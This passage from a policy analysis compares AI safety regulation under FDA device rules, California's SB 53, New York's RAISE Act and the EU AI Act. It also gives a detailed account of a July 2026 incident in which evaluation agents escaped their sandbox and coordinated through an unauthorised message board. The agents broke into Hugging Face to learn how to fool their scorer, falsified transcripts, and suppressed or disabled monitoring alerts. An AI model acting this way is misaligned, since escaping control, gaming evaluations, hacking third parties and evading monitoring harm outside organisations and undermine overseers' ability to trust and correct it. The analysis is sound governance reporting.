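The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). This might get useful devices to patients sooner, and no set of tests could cover every conversation. But the FDA would then rely more on monitoring, which is already the weaker part of the regime. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice, according to *GenAI*, by the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society. The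 paper isn't policy, though the FDA intends to follow it with formal guidance.

### What carries over to frontier models

Control over sales changes what a company gains by withholding information. A New York employer that hides its audit avoids trouble unless someone catches it, whereas a device maker that withholds required evidence can't sell the device, so the FDA doesn't have to detect the omission. The maker could still submit selective or false evidence, so the FDA needs staff who can spot it. Control over sales also doesn't guarantee openness to the public, as the thin summaries show.

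A regulator with the same power over frontier models would find it harder to decide what to approve. Most medical AI devices do one narrow task, and doctors broadly agree on what counts as success. In the Fibresolve study, surgical tissue was available to support the diagnosis for 95 percent of patients. Nobody has a comparable way to confirm that a general-purpose model is safe across everything people might ask of it. A frontier model may also detect that it is being tested, which an X-ray program does not. And approval before sale would come too late to prevent harm a model causes while its developer uses it in-house.

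The change plan may be easier to copy. An AI developer's safety framework already resembles one, because it also sets out tests and responses in advance. The main difference is that the FDA must approve a device maker's pass mark, and the maker can lose the right to sell the product if it departs from the plan.

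## California's SB 53: publishing a safety plan and keeping to it

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. This gives the framework some of the legal force of a medical device's change plan, though no state agency has to approve the framework first.

State senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 53 after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a broader bill Wiener had written the year before. Anthropic supported SB 53. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, complained that developers would have to prepare for hypothetical risks instead of dealing with actual harms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety* (2025).

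### Who must do what

The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

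California keeps no register of these companies. In January 2026, LawAI could identify only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI counted as large (*Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*). The list has probably grown since, but outsiders have to estimate how much computation each developer used.

| Duty | Who has it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and comply with it | Large developers | Review every year, publish material changes within 30 days |
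| Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers, with more detail from large ones | By the time of release |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery |

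*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics that the framework must cover. A developer must describe how it uses recognised standards, sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, applies safeguards, and reviews the thresholds and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe how it uses outside assessors, protects unreleased model weights, responds to incidents, organises its internal governance, updates the framework, and manages risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets round oversight.

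The report on each model can be part of a system card. A smaller developer gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large one also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

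The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about their compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time. This seems sensible, since developers often don't know how their models will behave. But the exemption covers only statements, so a developer that breaks its framework can't use it to excuse the breach.

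### What counts as a critical safety incident

The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that the definition excludes cyberattacks directed by a person, however large.

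A critical safety incident is any of the following:

1. someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

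If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a model that could help someone make a dangerous virus, the theft clause would not require the developer to tell the state until the theft had hurt somebody. By then the warning would be much less useful, and the developer might never connect the injury to the theft.

The clause on catastrophic risk has a similar problem. If an unsupervised model carried out a cyberattack that caused $200 million in damage, its developer could argue that no catastrophe had occurred, because the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. The loss-of-control clause requires physical injury, so it doesn't cover an escape that affects only computers, such as the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

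Only the deception clause can apply before anyone comes to harm, but it relies heavily on the developer's judgement. For example, an AI agent might delete its logs to hide that it used a password it was not supposed to have. The developer need not report this if it happened in a test for deception. If it happened during ordinary work, the developer still has to decide whether it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, or only that the agent cut corners to finish a coding task. If the deception goes undetected, the developer has nothing to report, because the 15-day reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident.

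Earlier versions of the bill covered more incidents, but legislators narrowed some reportable categories to incidents that actually cause harm, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). By contrast, *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that three of the four reporting triggers in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, require no harm, so the theft of weights would be reportable in itself.

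A developer's report gives the incident's date, a short description, the developer's reasons for thinking the incident qualifies, and whether internal use was involved. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. All other reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must review them. According to the reporting rules, also on Counsel Stack, members of the public can report incidents too, but they have no right to see developers' reports.

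### A standard the developer writes

Under SB 53, developers write their own safety standards, and the state can penalise them for falling short. The law doesn't limit how dangerous a model may be, or specify which tests it must pass or what safeguards it needs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the bill as simply requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks.

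Requiring developers to keep to their own published plans gives them a reason to promise little. Suppose developer A promises in its framework that two outside laboratories will test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, while developer B promises only to consider outside testing where appropriate. A then releases a model that only one laboratory has tested, and B releases one without outside testing after considering it and deciding against it. Only A has broken the law, although its model had more outside testing.

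The usual defence of SB 53 is that a modest promise may be worth more than an ambitious one if the state can enforce only the modest one. Before the law, developers published safety frameworks but had no general legal duty to follow them. *Frontier AI regulations*, by the evaluation group METR, emphasises that these commitments are now legally binding. A developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version with a justification, which gives journalists and rivals something to criticise. This should help preserve promises developers have already made, but it gives them much less reason to make new ones.

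A developer also has some room to change its promises when they become inconvenient. The law gives it 30 days to publish a material change, so it could apparently relax a requirement, release a model the next day and explain the change a month later. It would still have to be careful in the model's report, which is due at release and must cover the steps it took to follow the framework.

Outside audits would have made it harder for developers to break their promises unnoticed. Until September 2025, the bill required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030. The auditor would have judged whether the developer had substantially complied with its own safety protocol and sent the attorney general a summary, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Legislators dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns. They also cut the maximum penalty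 from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. The final law requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but it appears to let them say that they use none.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. That category is for models that could help cause significant cyber harm, especially if automated or used at scale.

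The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project argued that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached this risk level and that OpenAI had released it without these safeguards.

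OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the intended meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, but admitted that it had no definitive way to measure this ability.

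Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently. It added that OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

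The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing state law but would not confirm or deny an investigation. No public enforcement action over the complaint is known.

A court could settle what the framework meant by reading it. Whether the model had long-range autonomy is a harder question because OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. Rost would call this self-referential opacity. Publication did help, because without the framework and the safety report, the Midas Project would have had no case. But developers can also learn from the dispute that vague wording can be useful, since a loosely worded promise barely constrains a company that can resolve the ambiguity in its own favour on the day of a release.

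### What a million dollars deters

The attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity, under Business and Professions Code section 22757.15. A developer profits from a breach, on average, when its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. A developer counts as large only if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

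Suppose such a company expects a new model to bring in $50 million a year, or about $137,000 a day. Its framework requires a further test that would delay the launch by two weeks and cost $1.9 million in sales. The company would make more money by skipping the test, even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. If the chance of that penalty is one in ten, the expected cost is $100,000, which is less than a day's sales. A company with 40 times the revenue, and 40 times the sales from its new model, would earn back the maximum penalty in less than five hours.

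These figures overstate the gain because sales are not profit and a delay may only postpone sales. The penalty could also be higher, since the law doesn't explain how to count violations and no court is known to have ruled on the question. If a court treated each day as a separate violation, with a limit of $1 million each, a 100-day breach could cost $100 million. With a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the expected penalty would be $10 million, more than enough to make the company run the test.

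The penalty section is an even weaker deterrent for smaller frontier developers, because it mentions only large ones. A smaller developer must report incidents and avoid misleading the public, but the section sets no penalty if it doesn't. The attorney general might have to rely on other laws, as in the state's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. That suit alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

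A developer could also lose customers over a proven violation, but the state has to detect it first, which takes people who understand the technology. In late 2025, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

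### Protection for employees who speak up

An employee can tell the state when a large developer breaks its own safety framework in a way no outsider would notice. Breaking the framework now violates the law as well as company policy, so California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports it to the government.

SB 53 goes further for "covered employees", whom *Labor Code section 1107* defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can also report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but not to a newspaper.

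If a company fires a covered employee after such a report, the employee must show that the report probably contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway. Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025) also sets out the internal channel that large developers must provide. Covered employees can use it anonymously, and they receive monthly updates on the company's investigation. Officers and directors must see the reports at least once a quarter, except those that accuse them.

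Employees can report a violation of SB 53 whether or not it has hurt anyone, so the San Francisco Public Press overstated the restriction when it reported that the final amendments left employees unprotected before harm occurs, except when they predict a catastrophe. But the amendments removed protections for contractors, who often test models for dangerous behaviour. It is also unclear which employees are "covered". A security engineer might qualify, while a researcher who finds a dangerous ability while working on something else might not. And an employee who wants to report a lawful but dangerous practice has to judge whether it could kill or injure more than 50 people, which even a specialist may be unable to estimate.

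The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower. LawAI considers this too little to deter a large developer, though an employee who sues could also win damages and a court order.

### Models that stay inside the company

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. It is the hardest activity for outsiders to monitor, because an internal model has no customers to complain about it and no independent researchers to test it. The internal model may also be more dangerous than the public version. Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let these models change the company's code or start training runs, so a model can influence the design of its successors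 before anyone outside knows it exists.

SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more explicitly than the other rules Kwon and Casper compare. But SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer doesn't have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally. The developer's framework must cover how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" in-house, but the law doesn't define "extensively." If 20 researchers try a new model, then 500 engineers start using it, and eventually it runs overnight on the company's whole codebase, the developer can decide when the use became extensive.

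Internal models can also change faster than the reporting schedule. A company that sells a model needs to keep it fairly stable for customers, but it can retrain an internal model every day and keep connecting it to new tools. If each daily update raised a model's score on some dangerous task by half a percent, no single update would look important, but after 60 days the score would be 35 percent higher. The developer decides which changes are substantial enough to disclose, so the state might learn nothing until the next quarterly summary.

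Even then, the state receives only a summary of the developer's risk assessment. To check a summary's conclusion that a model is unlikely to evade control, an official would need to know which version the developer tested, what tools it had, how hard the testers tried to make it misbehave, and what had gone wrong in daily use. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to provide any of this evidence, and Kwon and Casper find no independent mechanism for verifying the summary. The summaries are also exempt from public records requests, though an earlier version of the bill would have made developers publish information about these assessments.

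The summaries are confidential for a good reason, since a candid one might describe weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. But confidentiality would be easier to justify if the officials who read the summaries could test them. Kwon and Casper point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with access to monitoring data. California has nothing similar, so it depends on employees to reveal what a summary leaves out. If a company trained a frontier model and never released it, the state might not know to ask for a summary.

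### New York's version

New York has adopted much of the same law, with a stronger regulator. After the legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, OpenAI and an industry-funded political group lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul to align it with SB 53. Hochul proposed replacing the whole text with language almost word for word from California's, according to the San Francisco Public Press, but the bill's sponsors kept some stronger provisions. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

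| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how the developer "handles" each topic |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Changes to the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries | Developer decides | The regulator must agree |
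| Register of large developers | No | Yes, published |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

A developer that discovers an incident on 1 March has until 16 March to report it to California, but only until about 4 March to report it to New York. Under *Section 1422* of New York's General Business Law, the reporting period can begin when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. But New York's definition of a critical safety incident is nearly the same as California's, so New York will mostly learn about the same rare events sooner.

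New York's more important addition is an office within its Department of Financial Services. Section 1429 lets the office write rules and consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. California's emergency office has much narrower powers, mainly to accept federal incident rules in place of its own. If developers write vague frameworks or thin summaries, New York may be able to respond without a new law.

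The New York office will also know which companies it oversees. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, a large developer must register before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state, and must renew every two years. The register will list companies but not the models they use internally. Registered developers share the office's running costs, so its budget need not come entirely from taxpayers. The penalty for failing to register is $1,000 a day, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue.

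Like California, New York doesn't require an independent check of what developers report. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower provisions, but New York's general labour law protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to the public.

### What the first reports can reveal

In *Trust but Verify*, published in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step. They think it was reasonable to let companies design their own safety practices, because companies have much of the expertise. Singer also worked on the California report that inspired the law, so this is a sympathetic assessment.

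Even so, Singer and colleagues think California has a lot left to do. It has to decide how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports, and it needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. They also want the state to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, and to prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Such research would take place inside companies, which makes internal deployment a more urgent concern. Independent experts may be hard to find. One contributor to the assessment has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's emergency office.

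The public has not yet seen any official figures on incidents. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report that combines information about the incidents it has reviewed and leaves out identifying details. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that little went wrong, that developers failed to notice or report incidents, or that most of what went wrong fell outside the law's definition of an incident.

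Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, California's Department of Technology must also review the law's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, and recommend any changes by the same date and every year after that. The section does not require it to review the definition of a critical safety incident.

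## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

California's definition of a critical safety incident had its first serious test in July 2026, when AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was evaluating their hacking ability. Hundreds of them then worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, in search of ways to cheat on the evaluation. The break-in injured nobody, and in the state's view the law did not require OpenAI to report it.

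### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI had warnings for more than six weeks before the break-in. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the earliest to around 26 May, when an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and going online without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal server, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, made some fixes and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July.

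Several people at OpenAI therefore knew part of what had happened, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Agents reached the internet again on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, partly with AI tools that look for unusual activity. On 16 July it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but it did not know which model was used. It had also reported the attack to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, wanting to know whether OpenAI's data was safe.

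On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert about agents in its own systems. Staff did not at first connect the alert with Hugging Face, but a day later they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. OpenAI took a week from the end of the attack to identify its own agents as responsible. It disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

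In that first announcement, OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and accepted that its models were responsible. It did not mention the warnings in May, June and early July, which came out in the August technical report.

Three outside reviewers published their own account on 26 August, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and they took no payment from OpenAI. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, and the company gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of these had joined the attack.

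The reviewers also disagreed with OpenAI about the agents' motive. OpenAI had announced that the agents were trying to get the test's answers, but the reviewers concluded that their main aim was to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the reason for the attack.

The review's terms left out much of what a regulator would want to know. The review covered 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the events of May, and it did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the reviewers also agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version, although the reviewers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions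 beyond what they note. They had not seen OpenAI's technical report before its release and did not check its claims. The public record of who inside OpenAI saw which warning therefore depends largely on OpenAI's own account.

### Why California's reporting duty did not apply

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm.

| Reportable incident | What happened |
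|---|---|
| Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, leading to death or injury | No reported theft of weights, and no injuries |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | No deaths or injuries, and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| The developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but there were no injuries |
| A model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk | Open to argument |

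At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. A spokesperson for the office later told Mission Local that the law was never intended to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Snow was clearly right about the three categories that require harm, but the deception category is harder to dismiss. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking. Wijk and colleagues, who published 16 days after Snow spoke, found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated.

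OpenAI would still have a good defence. The reviewers saw only small-scale falsification. Where agents' written reasoning discussed tampering with transcripts, the purpose was always to trick the automated scorer, never people. A court might well decide that fooling a scoring program does not count as deceiving the developer, or that it does not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The public can't tell whether OpenAI's confidential summaries to the state on internal use contained any hint of the earlier warnings. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

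### Similar incidents, and the figure of 80

Other developers soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, and more cases involving OpenAI became public. The table draws on Mission Local and on ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

| Developer | What its models got into | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organisations | Anthropic announced it |
| Meta | One company | Meta announced it |
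| Google | Three companies, in May | Google confirmed it after The Wall Street Journal asked |
| OpenAI | A German website, in May | Reuters reported it |
| OpenAI | An Australian health statistics site, on 18 June | Australia's prime minister announced it in September |

KQED had warned in July that Google, Meta and others might have something to disclose despite their silence, and at least two of them did. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach in his country.

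The cases at Google and Meta happened in tests run by the same contractor, the security company Irregular. A spokesperson for Irregular said that Meta's case involved a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. The public had to piece this connection together from separate announcements. A regulator that received reports from every developer could look for shared causes like this one.

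Nobody outside the companies knows how common such incidents are. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. California says OpenAI admitted to state attorney general Rob Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That is more than the company had disclosed or outsiders had found, according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

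Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, and that nobody has confirmed 80 separate cyberattacks. Some of the incidents may never have left OpenAI's network. OpenAI had said on 28 July that it had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in, and the two statements could both be true. Outsiders would need a description of each incident to check, which the state says OpenAI has refused to provide.

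### The state's lawsuit

The California Department of Justice, which Bonta heads, announced a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI around the start of October. On 16 November, it sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court.

The state alleges that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by misleading customers and the public about the safety of its testing, and by allowing its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also alleges a public nuisance (a condition that harms a community or a considerable number of people), arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

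Much of the case is likely to depend on whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Department of Justice calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. In its technical report, OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test tasks that were impossible to complete, but concedes that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. The automated review system for OpenAI's commercial products was not in use during the tests. When OpenAI ran it on records of the incident, the company found that the system would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These admissions appear to help the state more than OpenAI.

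The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation. It says the company answered subpoenas with some public information, its own blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe selected incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* reports that the state says the full scope of the problem is still unknown because OpenAI has not answered detailed questions.

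OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he points to the detailed reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened, and says the company has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. In a separate suit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups ask for court orders against Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI.

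The state wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works, including monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties could reach $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled customers, they could reach $2.5 billion per defendant. The court orders would probably matter more to OpenAI than a $400,000 penalty.

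### What it means to rely on older law

The front page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a role, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices, which lets the state base a claim on a breach of another statute. The state also accuses OpenAI of breaking its own internal policies and making misleading statements about safety. SB 53 has similar rules against departing from a published safety framework and misleading the public about catastrophic risk. But the state could have brought the two claims it has emphasised even if SB 53 had never passed.

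One clear advantage of general law here is that it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollars. Bonta's office could therefore investigate an incident that the Office of Emergency Services did not consider reportable, and by asking questions it obtained the figure of 80, which the new reporting law had not revealed.

Lawsuits are slow and usually start after the damage is done. The state sued four months after the break-in. A judge may have to decide how securely an AI company should test its models, and SB 53 provides no technical standard to apply.

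The case may also make other developers more guarded. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cites OpenAI's announcement that agents inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring, and its research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. OpenAI appears to have published both voluntarily. A lawyer at a rival company could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer. SB 53 could reduce this effect by making such reports compulsory, since staying silent would then also carry legal risk.

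### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it had not supported until after Governor Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to protect their systems against models that try to bypass internal security. OpenAI defined a serious incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

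That definition would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents downloaded private code. On 5 July, responders found that agents had also taken over one of OpenAI's own servers, which the definition might not cover. Outsiders would also learn little from monitoring unless developers had to report what they found. On 3 August, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

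Some observers suspected a commercial motive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, a chief executive who thinks large companies can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than their competitors. OpenAI has said that its improvements came at "great cost" and delayed its research, so a law requiring the same of everyone might leave smaller rivals further behind.

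This suspicion is reasonable, but much depends on whom the amendment would cover. A monitoring rule limited to large developers, as most of SB 53's duties are, would not affect start-ups. A rule covering all frontier developers could be expensive for a small company training one very large model. A rule that helps a large company can also still be worth having. Nathan Calvin of Encode mocked OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 but welcomed the request, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

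The request came in the last days of California's legislative session, and no such amendment is known to have passed. Senator Wiener believes the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. The bill would also have required annual outside audits. Newsom's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change.

### Did disclosure work?

OpenAI published far more than any law required. It disclosed its agents' role in the attack one day after discovering it, and later released a long report that included embarrassing details about its staff's decisions. It also gave outside reviewers access and reported the flaws its agents had exploited to the maker of the affected software. Anthropic and Meta made their own disclosures soon afterwards, and OpenAI's candour may have encouraged them.

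OpenAI had limited choice about going public. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it would probably have identified the source before long. Earlier incidents, which had no victim this capable, stayed private for longer. The public learned about the German website from journalists and about the Australian one from a prime minister. Voluntary disclosure seems to work best when someone else is about to reveal the incident anyway.

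The disclosure also came too late for Hugging Face. A legal duty to disclose could have helped only if it had applied to the warnings. Even then, its usefulness would have depended heavily on whether OpenAI had to report each of three discoveries within California's 15 days or New York's 72 hours.

| What OpenAI's staff found | Due within 15 days | Due within 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents going online without permission, around 26 May | 10 June | 29 May |
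| Suspicious activity linked to the hacking test, 27 June | 12 July | 30 June |
| Agents in control of an internal server, 5 July | 20 July | 8 July |

The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July. With a 15-day deadline, only the report about May would have been certain to arrive before then. With a 72-hour deadline, all three reports would have arrived in time, but officials would have had only three days to understand the last one and respond.

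Officials might not have done better than OpenAI's staff, who had the same facts and knew the system better, but still let the tests continue. California's emergency office also has no clear power to order a developer to stop a test. A legal duty to report might have helped more inside the company. If the people on call on 27 June had been required to report what they had found, they would probably have had to tell the leaders who did not yet know that the agents were communicating.

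## The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

California's emergency office concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI told the European Commission about it before telling the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU's AI Act has a broader reporting duty than SB 53, much larger fines, and a regulator that can ask for a model and test it. But lawyers disagree about how far the Act covers unreleased models.

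### What Article 55 requires

The Act reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold for a frontier model. The Commission can also add models to this group.

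Under the EU AI Act's *Article 55*, the developer of such a model must:

- evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them, with possible remedies, to the AI Office "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the equipment it runs on against cyberattacks.

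The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers. Commission guidance names four systemic risks, which The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists as biological attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks and large-scale manipulation. The Hugging Face break-in involved two of these risks.

Article 55 goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers to reduce their models' risks as well as describe them. In practice, though, the AI Office will rely largely on developers' own documents to judge whether they have done enough.

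### The Code of Practice

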